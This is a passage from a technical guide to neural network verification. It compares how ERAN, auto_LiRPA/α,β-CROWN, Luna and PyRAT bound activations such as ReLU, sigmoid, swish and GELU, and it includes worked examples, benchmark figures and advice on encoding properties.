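| `refinepoly`, `refinegpupoly` | RefinePoly, RefineGPUPoly | DeepPoly's lines, constraints for a solver, and joint constraints on groups of neurons |

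### DeepZ: parallel lines and shared error terms

DeepZ writes each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms:

a₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₚeₚ, with every eᵢ in [−1, 1].

Variables can share an error term, which records how they depend on each other. The set of values the variables can take together is called a zonotope. Affine steps are exact because they only add and scale the coefficients. In the worked example, x1 = e₁ and x2 = e₂, so h1 = e₁ + e₂ and h2 = e₁ − e₂.

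For an activation, DeepZ needs a slope λ, a constant m and a half-width r, such that the activation always lies between λv + m − r and λv + m + r. It then replaces the output by λv + m + r·e, where e is a new error term. For a ReLU whose interval straddles zero, the rule is

λ = u/(u − l), m = r = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Over [−2, 2] all three numbers are 0.5. This gives

ReLU(h1) = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃
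ReLU(h2) = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄
y = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄

so y lies in [−1, 3]. DeepPoly's bounds are [0, 3]. DeepZ's lower bound is worse because its lower line must have the same slope as the upper one, while DeepPoly can use a flat line at 0.

The area between the lines shows the same restriction. For DeepZ it is |l|·u, and for DeepPoly it is half of (u − l) times the smaller of |l| and u. Over [−3, 1] this makes 3 for DeepZ and 2 for DeepPoly. DeepPoly's area is never the larger of the two, and they are equal only if |l| = u. (That is the case in the worked example, where DeepPoly's bound is still better, so area is only a rough guide here too.)

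DeepZ has the advantage of running in a single forward pass, without back-substitution. But its running time grows with the perturbation, because each ReLU whose input range straddles zero adds an error term that all later steps must propagate.

The DeepZ paper gives one rule for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth S-shaped functions f:

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u))
m = ½(f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l))
r = ½(f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))

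Anyone who copies the last formula from the paper should add the outer brackets, which are missing there.

### DeepPoly's rule for sigmoid and tanh

DeepPoly doesn't require the two lines to be parallel. For g = sigmoid or g = tanh, Singh and colleagues' rule from 2019 uses two slopes, one from the straight line between the curve's end points and one from the derivatives:

λ = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l)
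λ′ = min(g′(l), g′(u))

| Pre-activation bounds | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | g(l) + λ(v − l) | g(u) + λ′(v − u) |
| l ≤ 0 < u | g(l) + λ′(v − l) | g(u) + λ′(v − u) |
| u ≤ 0 | g(l) + λ′(v − l) | g(u) + λ(v − u) |

The output interval is always [g(l), g(u)], and if l = u both lines are the constant g(l). The line joining the curve's end points is a valid lower line when the input interval is to the right of zero, where the curve bends downwards, and a valid upper line when it is to the left, where the curve bends upwards. When the input interval includes both sides of zero, that line is not a valid bound in general, so the rule uses the smaller of the derivatives at l and u as the slope of both lines, as DeepZ does.

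Take the sigmoid on [−1, 2]. The curve rises from σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 to σ(2) ≈ 0.881, and its derivatives at the two ends are about 0.197 and 0.105. The interval straddles zero, so both lines get slope 0.105:

lower line: 0.269 + 0.105(v + 1) = 0.105v + 0.374
upper line: 0.881 + 0.105(v − 2) = 0.105v + 0.671

The module also returns the interval [0.269, 0.881]. The lines are about 0.297 apart everywhere. At v = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, their values are 0.374 and 0.671.

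These lines are far from the tightest possible. The tangent at the middle of the interval, 0.235v + 0.505, is also a valid upper line, and at v = 0.5 its value is 0.62, compared with 0.72 for DeepPoly's upper line. But the tangent reaches 0.975 at v = 2. DeepPoly requires the interval to cover the lines, so a module that returned the tangent would have to report an upper bound of 0.975 instead of σ(2) = 0.881. The 2018 paper states that, for S-shaped functions, it minimizes the area only over pairs of lines that keep the output interval at [f(l), f(u)]. auto_LiRPA needs only valid lines, so a module written for it could return the tangent as it is.

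Max-pooling has a much cruder rule. If one input's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, the output always equals that input and the rule is exact. Otherwise DeepPoly bounds the output below by the input with the largest lower bound, and above by a constant, the largest upper bound. For inputs in [0, 2] and [1, 3], the output is at least the second input and at most 3, so the upper bound is no longer a function of neurons in earlier layers.

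### How much the rule mattered in 2019

Singh and colleagues tested the sigmoid and tanh rules on two MNIST networks with about 3,000 hidden neurons in six layers. Both networks were trained adversarially, on images that an attack had perturbed. The researchers took the first 100 test images, dropped those the network misclassified, and tried to certify the rest for pixel changes between 0.005 and 0.03. On the sigmoid network, DeepPoly certified 80% for changes of up to 0.03, and DeepZ certified 23%. On the tanh network, DeepPoly certified 94% for changes of up to 0.015, and DeepZ certified 1%. DeepPoly was also more than twice as fast, taking 15 seconds or less on average.

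The two analyses use the same lines for every interval that straddles zero. If all lines in a network came in parallel pairs, back-substitution and zonotopes would give the same bounds, apart from rounding. So the improvement that made the verifier useful on these networks probably comes from a small change to one rule. For intervals on one side of zero, DeepPoly replaces one of the two lines with the line between the end points.

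The results on large ReLU networks were less one-sided. On a convolutional MNIST network with about 35,000 hidden neurons, DeepPoly certified 43% and DeepZ 37% for changes of up to 0.3, but DeepPoly took 88 seconds on average and DeepZ took 17. For changes of up to 0.2, DeepZ certified slightly more, 79% to 78%, and took 7 seconds to DeepPoly's 61. Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks, but their table contradicts this. For a convolutional network, `deepzono` is worth trying as well.

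These are CPU times. GPUPoly, described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021), runs DeepPoly's relaxation on a GPU and tries to avoid back-substitution, the slowest step, by running a forward interval analysis first. Presumably this works because the relaxation of a ReLU is already exact when its input interval lies on one side of zero, so tighter input bounds wouldn't change it. Müller, Serre and colleagues report the same precision as DeepPoly and much shorter running times on most networks. The exception is adversarially trained networks, on which GPUPoly is no faster.

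### Adding a solver

RefineZono and RefinePoly start from the bounds of DeepZ and DeepPoly and can tighten them by using Gurobi to solve two kinds of optimisation problem. In a linear program, every neuron is a variable and the relaxations are constraints. The program doesn't substitute constraints backwards, so it can include both lower lines of a ReLU, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ v, without the exponential growth that limits DeepPoly to one.

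A mixed-integer program goes further and makes the ReLU exact. The usual way is to add a variable z that can only be 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u·z, r ≤ v − l(1 − z)

With `--complete True`, ERAN uses a mixed-integer program for complete verification. The program gives each ReLU a binary variable that selects one of two cases: the output equals the input, or the output is zero. The constraints use the pre-activation bounds from the first analysis, so the solver depends on that analysis being sound, and tighter bounds usually make its search shorter. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, ETH Zurich reports average times between 1.1 and 111 seconds, depending on the property. The encoding is exact because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so a finite number of such choices can't reproduce it exactly.

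When ERAN uses a solver, the same command can certify more images on a faster computer, because the default time limit for each kind of problem is one second. ERAN's guarantee against rounding errors also doesn't cover the solver.

### PRIMA: bounding neurons together

In the worked example a linear program still gives y ≤ 3, because at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 the relaxations allow both ReLU outputs to be 1.5. Changing the lines for a single ReLU can't remove this point without making the upper line unsound, because each ReLU's input, taken alone, can be anywhere in [−2, 2]. The separate relaxations don't account for the fact that h1 and h2 can't both be large, since h1 + h2 = 2·x1 is at most 2.

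A constraint on both neurons can include this:

r1 + r2 ≤ 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 1

The sum of the two separate upper lines ends in + 2 instead of + 1. The joint constraint is valid because its left side is convex in x1 and x2, its right side is linear, and the two sides are equal at all four corners of the input square, so the left side can't be larger anywhere inside. With h1 + h2 = 2·x1, the constraint becomes y ≤ x1 + 1, so y is at most 2, the true maximum.

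PRIMA, which ERAN uses inside RefinePoly, computes constraints of this type for groups of neurons, so an activation rule for PRIMA has to work with a region of several inputs instead of one interval. ERAN has such rules for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. ETH Zurich published results from runs around 2021 on a normally trained MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons. PRIMA certified 510 of 960 correctly classified images for changes of up to 0.026, and took 159 seconds on average. According to the same results, no verifier could certify more than 842 of the images, so about 330 remained undecided. A later tool, WraAct, computes joint constraints for more activations, including ELU and leaky ReLU.

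For the most precise incomplete analysis ETH Zurich recommends `refinepoly`, or `refinegpupoly` on a machine with a GPU, and for speed `deeppoly` or `gpupoly`.

### Whether ERAN still runs

ERAN looks like software from about 2022. In April 2024, the installation instructions in its README still used Gurobi 9.1.2 and required Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.11 or higher. The newest method listed in the README is PRIMA, from a January 2022 conference paper. In May 2026, the package index for the programming language OCaml still offered ELINA's packaged release as version 1.3.2, dated September 2021 (*package elina*, 2021). Package indexes often lag behind the source code, though, so this evidence doesn't establish when ERAN was last changed.

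There is also no good public evidence that the current versions of ERAN's dependencies work together. *Verifier Backends*, part of the documentation for the neural network specification language Vehicle, notes that ERAN has no continuous integration, the automatic tests that would show when a new TensorFlow release breaks it. (It notes the same about auto_LiRPA, but that tool has gained new features since, as late as December 2025.) One ERAN fork, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *mbp28 / eran*, requires the old version 1.5.0 of ONNX but accepts any version of TensorFlow and PyTorch. This combination can easily fail to install, though a fork is weak evidence about the original. The safest plan is to install ERAN in a container with Python and library versions from around 2021, and to run the example command above before trying a new network.

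### Adding an activation to ERAN or to auto_LiRPA

In auto_LiRPA, a user can add an activation by writing one Python class and registering it through `custom_ops`, without changing the library's code. ERAN documents no similar option, so a developer has to change both ERAN and ELINA. ERAN's Python code has to recognise the new operator in the network file and turn it into a new kind of assignment. ELINA's C code needs a DeepPoly rule for that assignment and then has to be recompiled. DeepZ needs its own version of the rule, with parallel lines, GPUPoly needs one in GPU code, and the solver-based analyses need constraints for the new activation. Someone who only wants to run `deeppoly` can skip these other analyses, and if the new function is S-shaped with its bend at zero, like tanh, the formulas above already give sound lines for it. For anything else, it is easier to start with auto_LiRPA,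 unless the proof depends on an analysis that only ERAN has, such as PRIMA.

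## Checking whether a verifier supports the network and the property

Before writing any code for an unusual activation, it is worth finding out what the existing tools handle. A user can make five checks without running a verifier:

1. Model format. Export the network to a format that the tool reads, run the exported file on a few test inputs, and compare the outputs with the original's. Any proof will be about the exported file.
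2. Operators. List every operator in the exported graph and look up each one, including reshapes and slices.
3. Input region. Try to write the region as one interval per input, because every tool below accepts a box.
4. Property. Write it as inequalities on the outputs, joined by AND and OR.
5. Hardware and licences. Find out whether the planned analysis needs a GPU or a commercial solver, and which Python version it needs.

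For an ONNX file, a few lines of Python do the second check:

```python
import onnx
from collections import Counter

graph = onnx.load("net.onnx").graph
print(Counter(node.op_type for node in graph.node))
```

The operator list for the toy network from the worked example should contain two matrix multiplications and one ReLU. A fully connected layer may appear as `Gemm` in one file and as `MatMul` followed by `Add` in another, while the α,β-CROWN tutorial calls it `linear`.

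### What four tools support

Luna is one of two further tools that read ONNX files and can replace or complement ERAN and auto_LiRPA. It is a C++ program that computes bounds by interval propagation, CROWN or α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu say in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) that they wrote it because calling Python code from a verifier in another language takes extra integration work and start-up time. Luna has no branch and bound, so it returns only "verified" or "unknown".

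PyRAT is a Python verifier from CEA, a French public research organisation. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes how it can run several analyses at once, including intervals, zonotopes and a version of DeepPoly, and combine their bounds. PyRAT came second in VNN-COMP 2024.

The first row of the table dates the entries in each column, except where a cell gives its own date.

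| | ERAN | auto_LiRPA with α,β-CROWN | Luna | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2024 | May–June 2026 | March 2026 | November 2024 |
| Model format | ONNX | PyTorch, ONNX | ONNX | ONNX; Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch with limits |
| Activations | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, max-pooling | ReLU, hard tanh, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, softmax | ReLU; sigmoid in CROWN only | ReLU, sigmoid, cast, floor, ceiling; max-pooling as ReLUs; no full list |
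| Other nonlinear operators | none listed | products, quotients, powers, exp, log, roots, trigonometric functions, max, min | none listed | products, quotients, powers |
| Input region | box, zonotope, geometric changes, moved pixels | box; in auto_LiRPA alone also norm balls, a few changed entries, synonyms | box | box; limited conditions that mix inputs and outputs |
| Property | robustness, ACAS Xu properties | inequalities with AND and OR | linear inequalities with AND and OR | conditions with AND, OR and NOT |
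| If the first bounds fail | optional solver | branch and bound | stops | branch and bound |
| Hardware | CPU, GPU for some analyses | CPU or GPU | CPU or GPU | CPU or GPU |
| Licence | Apache; Gurobi needed | BSD for auto_LiRPA; Gurobi for some benchmarks (March 2025) | modified BSD | not stated in the paper |

An operator missing from a table may still be supported. Li and colleagues describe their operator table as a list of "some" of the nonlinearities in α,β-CROWN. The table omits max-pooling, although auto_LiRPA has had adjustable bounds for it since 2021.

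Luna's list of supported operations is much shorter. LeCates and Wu report that it covers 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets of VNN-COMP 2025, and they leave softmax and products of two variables, both needed for Transformers, to future work. With both tools run on CPUs for the same number of optimisation steps, Luna's average bounds were tighter than auto_LiRPA's on five of the 11 sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. On a GPU, Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA.

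Much of Luna's speed advantage comes from starting faster. Luna starts in about 0.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA in 4.8, which accounts for nearly all of the difference on small networks. A Python script that bounds thousands of regions in one session starts up only once, so it would gain less from switching to Luna. Start-up time matters little on the larger CIFAR-100 networks, where Luna took 45 seconds on CPUs, compared with 137 for auto_LiRPA.

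The licences needed can depend on the analysis as well as the tool. According to a March 2025 copy of α,β-CROWN's installation notes, four older benchmark sets require a Gurobi licence. MathWorks has offered an interface to α,β-CROWN since MATLAB R2026a. The interface reads ONNX networks directly but needs a Parallel Computing Toolbox licence to use the GPU. auto_LiRPA's *Installation* page specifies a newer Python version than ERAN's instructions, so the two tools will probably need separate environments.

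### Three meanings of "supported"

An entry in a list of operators can mean that the tool has a relaxation made for that operator, that it splits the operator into simpler ones, or that it can only compute intervals for it.

Even relaxations made for the same function can differ a lot. For a sigmoid whose input interval straddles zero, Luna draws the upper line from the curve's left end point so that it touches the curve further right, and the lower line from the right end point so that it touches further left. It finds the touching points by binary search. Over [−1, 2] this gives

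lower line: 0.204v + 0.473
upper line: 0.236v + 0.505

The gap between these lines averages 0.05, while DeepPoly's lines for the same interval are 0.30 apart everywhere. Luna's sigmoid lines are fixed, though, because its α-CROWN adjusts only ReLU slopes. It therefore doesn't tighten the bounds for a network whose activations are all sigmoids.

Decomposing an activation into supported operations needs no special rule for that activation, but each piece usually adds its own error. Sometimes the decomposition loses no accuracy. For example, Luna doesn't list tanh, but tanh(v) = 2·sigmoid(2v) − 1, so a user can replace each tanh with a sigmoid and put the doubling and the subtraction into the neighbouring affine layers, where bounds are exact.

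For max-pooling, PyRAT uses the decomposition max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. An earlier tool, DNNV, used ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which has two more ReLUs to relax. If a lies in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3], then a − b lies in [−3, 1], and PyRAT's formula gives the upper bound

max(a, b) ≤ 0.25a + 0.75b + 0.75

DeepPoly's special rule for max-pooling gives a constant bound of 3. The decomposed bound can reach 3.5, but it is only 1.5 at a = 0, b = 1. Because it still depends on a and b, later terms can cancel part of it.

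If a tool has only interval bounds for an operator, the backward pass can bound that operator only with two horizontal lines. In the worked example, horizontal lines for the ReLUs would give y ≤ 4 instead of y ≤ 3, which is no tighter than plain intervals. In auto_LiRPA, a `Bound` class can have interval bounds without backward ones, so a successful run with `method="IBP"` doesn't show that `CROWN` will work.

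Support also changes over time. When Paulsen and Wang compared tools in 2022, neither GELU nor hard tanh had its own relaxation, but Li and colleagues' May 2026 table lists both.

A listed operator name helps only if the graph uses the same name. GELU is v·Φ(v), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and an exporter can write it either as one node or as a chain of divisions, additions and multiplications around the error function, `Erf`. Li and colleagues' table lists `gelu` but not `erf`. The operator count shows which version the file contains.

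If a network ends in a softmax and the property is only about which class has the highest score, the user can remove the softmax before exporting, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Lemesle and colleagues say PyRAT removes unneeded softmax layers automatically.

PyRAT's rule for casts, which convert decimals to integers in compressed networks, needs testing before use. The PyRAT paper gives the output as x ± 0.5 in one half of the formula and x + 0.5 ± 0.5 in the other. For x = 1.9, these ranges are [1.4, 2.4] and [1.9, 2.9], and neither contains 1, the result of a cast that drops the decimals. The formula may be misprinted in the paper but correct in the code.

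### Fitting the input region into a box

α,β-CROWN, Luna and PyRAT all start from a box. Replacing another region by a box around it is sound but can make the region far too large. A ball of radius ε in the ordinary Euclidean norm fits in a box whose sides have length 2ε, but the corners are ε√n from the centre. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, they are 28 times as far away as any point in the ball. For such balls it is better to use auto_LiRPA directly, with `norm=2`.

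Inputs also often change together. Brightening an image, for example, can shift every pixel by the same amount, but a box lets each pixel move separately. ERAN accepts a zonotope for such inputs, with the shared error terms in a text file. According to ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, this works only with `deepzono` and `refinezono`.

The other tools can handle the same region if the user puts an affine layer in front of the network. The new input is the brightness change e, and the layer computes x₀ + e·(1, …, 1). Affine layers are exact, so the added layer loses no precision, and splitting is much easier with only one input. In the toy network, setting x1 = x2 = e with e in [−1, 1] makes h1 = 2e and h2 = 0. The backward pass then gives y ≤ e + 1, so the upper bound on y is 2, which is exact, compared with 3 on the full square.

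ERAN also has a mode for images whose pixels move. `--delta` limits how far each pixel can move, and `--gamma` limits how much neighbouring pixels' movements can differ. The other three tools do not list this kind of input region.

### Encoding AND and OR

An AND condition is simple to prove because the verifier can prove each part separately. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN puts all the parts on the stack for branch and bound and reports success when it has proved every one.

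For an OR condition, F₁(x) > 0 or F₂(x) > 0, α,β-CROWN computes both functions as entries of one output vector. It proves the condition on a box if at least one entry has a positive lower bound there. This test is sound, but it can fail even with exact bounds, because different parts of the box may satisfy different conditions. For example, if F₁ = x + 0.1 and F₂ = 0.1 − x on [−1, 1], at least one is positive at every x, but both have a lower bound of −0.9. Splitting the interval at 0 completes the proof, because F₂ is at least 0.1 on the left half and F₁ is at least 0.1 on the right half.

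Luna also puts the alternatives of an OR into one matrix and accepts the property if any of them holds on the whole region. Since Luna never splits the region, it returns "unknown" for the example above, and the user has to split it. LeCates and Wu found auto_LiRPA faster than Luna on some properties of one benchmark set, including all of its if-then properties. They attribute this to auto_LiRPA's shortcuts for common kinds of property, which Luna doesn't have.

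For mixed conditions, the user or the tool first rewrites the formula as an AND of ORs. For example, ((F₁ or F₂) and F₃) or F₄ becomes

(F₁ or F₂ or F₄) and (F₃ or F₄)

where each Fᵢ stands for Fᵢ(x) > 0. This is always possible, but long formulas can grow considerably.

New users can easily reverse a condition in VNN-LIB, the text format that VNN-COMP uses for properties, because the competition's files describe a violation of the property. A file for "y is always below 3.5" contains the condition y ≥ 3.5. Negation also turns AND into OR, so a file for "the first of three scores is always the highest" contains the condition that the second is at least as high as the first OR the third is. PyRAT's own format states the desired property directly, as in `y0 >= 3`. Running one property known to be true and one known to be false will catch a reversed condition.

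### Turning a curved region into an implication

Some properties need to hold only in a curved region. A verifier that accepts only boxes can still handle them, because "if x is in the region, then the condition holds" means the same as "x is outside the region, or the condition holds". Li and colleagues use this equivalence to turn a property on a curved region into an OR condition on a surrounding box.

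Suppose we want to prove that x1 + x2 < 1.8 on the disk of radius 1. This is false on the surrounding square, where the sum reaches 2. The OR condition is

x1² + x2² − 1 > 0 or 1.8 − x1 − x2 > 0

On the whole square, the lower bounds are −1 and −0.2, so they prove neither condition. We can cut the square into sixteen smaller ones with sides of 0.5. On fifteen of them, x1 + x2 is at most 1.5, so the second condition holds. The other is the corner square where both inputs lie in [0.5, 1], which we cut into four. On three of these pieces, the sum is at most 1.75, so the second condition holds again. On the last, both inputs are at least 0.75, so x1² + x2² is at least 1.125. This piece therefore lies outside the disk, and the first condition holds.

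auto_LiRPA's norm ball gives x1 + x2 ≤ 1.42 on the same disk in one pass, without any cuts. The implication takes more computation but works for many more shapes, since any function made of supported operators can describe the region. Its operators belong in the second check as well, because they become part of the graph.

Li and colleagues need this for control systems. To show that a machine returns to rest, they look for a function V that gets smaller at every step, and they have to prove this only where V(x) ≤ ρ, for some constant ρ. Requiring it on the entire box is likely to fail even when V is a valid choice. If g(x) is the next state, the condition on the box is

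V(x) > ρ or V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0

The state doesn't move at the rest point, so V(x) − V(g(x)) is exactly 0 there and splitting can't prove that it is positive. The tutorial's code therefore accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁶.

### What missing support looks like

An error at import is the easiest to diagnose. Luna needs a converter for every type of ONNX node, and auto_LiRPA needs a `Bound` class for every operator name, so an unknown operator should stop either tool before it computes any bounds. The user can then rewrite the operator in terms of others or add a module for it. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes how to add one, including how to make the activation appear in the graph under its own name.

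A NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result, can appear when a formula overflows. Suppose someone writes tanh as (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ)/(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ). In 32-bit arithmetic eᵛ becomes infinite once v exceeds about 88.7, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. Loose pre-activation bounds can reach such values even if no real input does. Any comparison with NaN is false, so a script that checks for `lb <= 0` and otherwise reports success will count a NaN as a proof. A safer test is

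```python
proved = torch.isfinite(lb).all() and (lb > 0).all()
```

Looser bounds are harder to notice because the run finishes normally. Decomposition isn't visible in the final numbers, so the operator count is the best warning. Running both `IBP` and `CROWN` on a network with several layers also helps, because identical bounds may mean that the relaxations are mostly horizontal lines.

PyRAT can also silently lose the guarantee that its bounds cover rounding errors. On a CPU, it can provide this guarantee by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, but Lemesle and colleagues say this mode isn't available on a GPU. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's bounds are sound only up to rounding, whatever the hardware.

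The answer "unknown" has the most possible causes. PyRAT separates out runs that ran out of time by reporting them as "Timeout". To narrow down the other causes, the user can shrink the input region almost to a single point where the property clearly holds. The relaxations should be nearly exact there, so if the answer is still "unknown", the likely cause is the encoding of the property, the scaling of the inputs or a badly supported operator. If verification succeeds on the small region but fails on a larger one, the bounds are probably too loose for the larger region.

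## Leaving an unusual activation to be split into simpler operations

Swish, the function x·sigmoid(x), is a common alternative to ReLU. Li and colleagues' operator table doesn't include it, but it does list `sigmoid` and `mul`, which is usually enough for a verifier that works on graphs. If a model's code contains `x * torch.sigmoid(x)`, the exported graph has one node for the sigmoid and one for the multiplication. auto_LiRPA has a class for each, so it computes sound bounds without the user writing any extra code. This method, called *decomposition*, bounds each operation separately and combines the results.

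Splitting a formula into simpler operations to bound it is an older idea than neural network verification. Tsoukalas and Mitsos (2014), in *Multivariate McCormick relaxations*, trace it to a 1976 paper by McCormick, which gave one rule for bounding a product and another for bounding a function of one variable applied to another function. Applying such rules repeatedly gives bounds for any formula made of simple operations. For most networks, Xu and colleagues need rules for only three kinds of operation: affine, nonlinear with one input, and nonlinear with two. A product of two variable matrices, for example, consists of products of their entries followed by sums.

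Combining the pieces works as in any other part of the graph, and only the nonlinear pieces add error, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes. Swish has two of them. The usual tanh formula for GELU,

0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))),

has three: the cube, the tanh and the product with x.

### The four planes for a product

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. The four McCormick inequalities are

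L1: xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y
L2: xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
U1: xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y
U2: xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

L1 comes from expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, as before. The other three come from expanding (u_x − x)(u_y − y), (u_x − x)(y − l_y) and (x − l_x)(u_y − y), which can't be negative either.

At the centre of the rectangle, L1 and L2 are both (u_x − l_x)(u_y − l_y)/4 below the product. They also have the same volume under them, so a module can't use volume to choose between them. Any weighted average of the two is also sound. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) use such averages in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* to make the relaxation adjustable, with one weight between L1 and L2 and another between U1 and U2.

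### Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]

Paulsen and Wang use this interval to show what auto_LiRPA does with swish. Write s for sigmoid(x). The verifier first bounds the sigmoid by two lines:

0.11x + 0.35 ≤ s ≤ 0.22x + 0.51

It also needs an interval for s. The sigmoid is about 0.182 at −1.5 and 0.996 at 5.5, and cutting these values after two decimals gives [0.18, 0.99], which reproduces the paper's result. For the lower bound on swish, L1 gives

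x·s ≥ 0.18x − 1.5s + 0.27

The coefficient of s is negative, so the verifier replaces s by its upper line:

x·s ≥ 0.18x − 1.5(0.22x + 0.51) + 0.27 = −0.15x − 0.495

For the upper bound, U2 gives

x·s ≤ 0.99x − 1.5s + 1.485

Here too the coefficient of s is negative, but an upper bound now calls for the sigmoid's lower line:

x·s ≤ 0.99x − 1.5(0.11x + 0.35) + 1.485 = 0.825x + 0.96

Together these are the bounds that Paulsen and Wang print, −0.15x − 0.495 ≤ swish(x) ≤ 0.825x + 0.96.

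| x | Lower line | swish(x) | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.270 | −0.274 | −0.278 |
| 0 | −0.495 | 0 | 0.960 |
| 2 | −0.795 | 1.762 | 2.610 |
| 5.5 | −1.320 | 5.478 | 5.498 |

Rounding makes the printed bounds in the first row slightly unsound, with the lower line above the curve and the upper line below it at −1.5. With exact coefficients, both lines meet the curve there, which leaves no room for error. Moving the lower line down and the upper line up far enough to offset the rounding makes the bounds sound. For instance, −0.15x − 0.50 and 0.825x + 0.97 are sound.

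The upper line is about as good as a line can be. With exact coefficients it joins the curve's two end points, and every upper line has to be at least that high at both ends. (Paulsen and Wang describe LinSyn's upper line as slightly better. The difference may come from rounding, or from auto_LiRPA using a looser line for the sigmoid than the best one.)

The lower line is a loose bound. At x = 5.5 it is −1.32, while swish is 5.48. The line slopes downwards on an interval where swish mostly rises. Since swish never goes below −0.279, a horizontal line at −0.28 would be a tighter lower bound almost everywhere on the interval.

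### Where the looseness comes from

The product rule receives one interval for x and one for s, and treats them as independent. Its planes must therefore be valid on the whole rectangle, including the corner where x is 5.5 and s is 0.18. No input produces that pair, because s is 0.996 when x is 5.5.

L1 is exact at three corners of the rectangle, but swish passes through only one of them, x = −1.5 and s = 0.18. Swish also passes through the fourth corner, where x and s are both at their upper ends and L1 has its largest error.

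At this end of the interval, most of the error comes from the product rule. At x = 5.5, L1 gives about −0.2 instead of 5.48, even with the true value of s. The sigmoid's relaxation also contributes, because its upper line has climbed to 1.72 by then, which lowers the result further to −1.32. Paulsen and Wang attribute the looseness to this relaxation, which loses some information about x, so the multiplication step partly loses the connection between its two inputs.

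With the same rounded numbers, choosing L2 gives the lower line 1.595x − 3.52, which is close to the curve at the right end but moves the problem to the left end, where the line falls to −5.91. Adjusting the weight between L1 and L2 helps to a limited extent. At the midpoint, x = 2, where swish is 1.76, no combination of weight and sound sigmoid lines can raise the lower line above about −0.25.

The simplest case of the same problem is x·x on [−1, 1]. L1 gives −2x − 1, L2 gives 2x − 1, and their average is −1, although a square is never negative. Li and colleagues' table lists `square` and `pow` as separate operators, so writing `x**2` is safer than relying on the tool to detect that both factors are the same.

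The problem is much smaller on narrow intervals, because the error of the product rule depends on the widths of the two factors' intervals multiplied together. On [−1.5, 5.5], the decomposed lines for swish are 3.4 apart on average. On [1, 2], which is one seventh as wide, they are only about 0.09 apart, a gap almost forty times smaller. The figure for [1, 2] bounds the sigmoid below by the line through its end points and above by its tangent at the midpoint.

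### What decomposition cost in 2022

Paulsen and Wang measured the effect of this splitting on whole networks. They added LinSyn, which bounds an activation as a whole, to auto_LiRPA as a bounding module and compared its bounds with auto_LiRPA's own. Both methods therefore used the same code to traverse the graph.

They trained nine networks. Three were four-layer convolutional networks for MNIST, with 2,608 neurons each. Three were five-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with 5,376 neurons each. Three were LSTMs that classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. For each network they drew 100 random test inputs, removed the misclassified ones, and tried to certify the rest. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. In the sentences, only the numbers that encode the first word could change, each by up to 0.04.

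| Network | Certified, decomposed | Certified, LinSyn | Seconds, decomposed | Seconds, LinSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, swish | 0.34 | 0.76 | 15 | 796 |
| MNIST, GELU | 0.01 | 0.72 | 359 | 814 |
| MNIST, Log-Log | 0.00 | 0.24 | 38 | 867 |
| CIFAR-10, swish | 0.03 | 0.35 | 69 | 1,077 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1,217 | 1,163 |
| CIFAR-10, Log-Log | 0.59 | 0.69 | 98 | 717 |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 0.93 | 0.91 | 37 | 1,074 |
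| LSTM, hard tanh | not supported | 0.64 | – | 2,300 |
| LSTM, Log-Log | 0.16 | 0.82 | 1,072 | 2,859 |

On the convolutional networks with swish and GELU, decomposition certified less than half as many inputs as LinSyn, and often almost none. LinSyn's intervals for the output scores were often two to five times narrower. The networks were small and each was tested on at most 100 inputs, so differences of a few hundredths in the fraction certified mean little, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.72 is far too large to be chance.

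GELU did worse than swish, as expected from its longer formula. It also took much longer to decompose, 359 seconds on MNIST against 15 for swish. This is probably because each nonlinear piece needs its own pre-activation bounds, which can take another backward pass to compute. On CIFAR-10, decomposing GELU was slightly slower than running LinSyn.

Decomposition was far faster in most other rows. On MNIST with swish, LinSyn took 53 times as long as decomposition, though Paulsen and Wang call the two speeds comparable overall.

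### Why LSTM gates lose little

In the standard LSTM, decomposition did slightly better than LinSyn, certifying 0.93 against 0.91. An LSTM also contains products, sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) and x·sigmoid(y), but x and y are two different neurons. Based on their intervals alone, x can be at its upper end while y is at its lower end, so the rectangle includes no impossible pairs. The remaining error comes mainly from relaxing the sigmoid and the tanh.

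Because x and y both depend on the same sentence, some pairs of values may be impossible. But a module that receives only an interval for each can't rule those pairs out, whether it bounds the product as a whole or in pieces.

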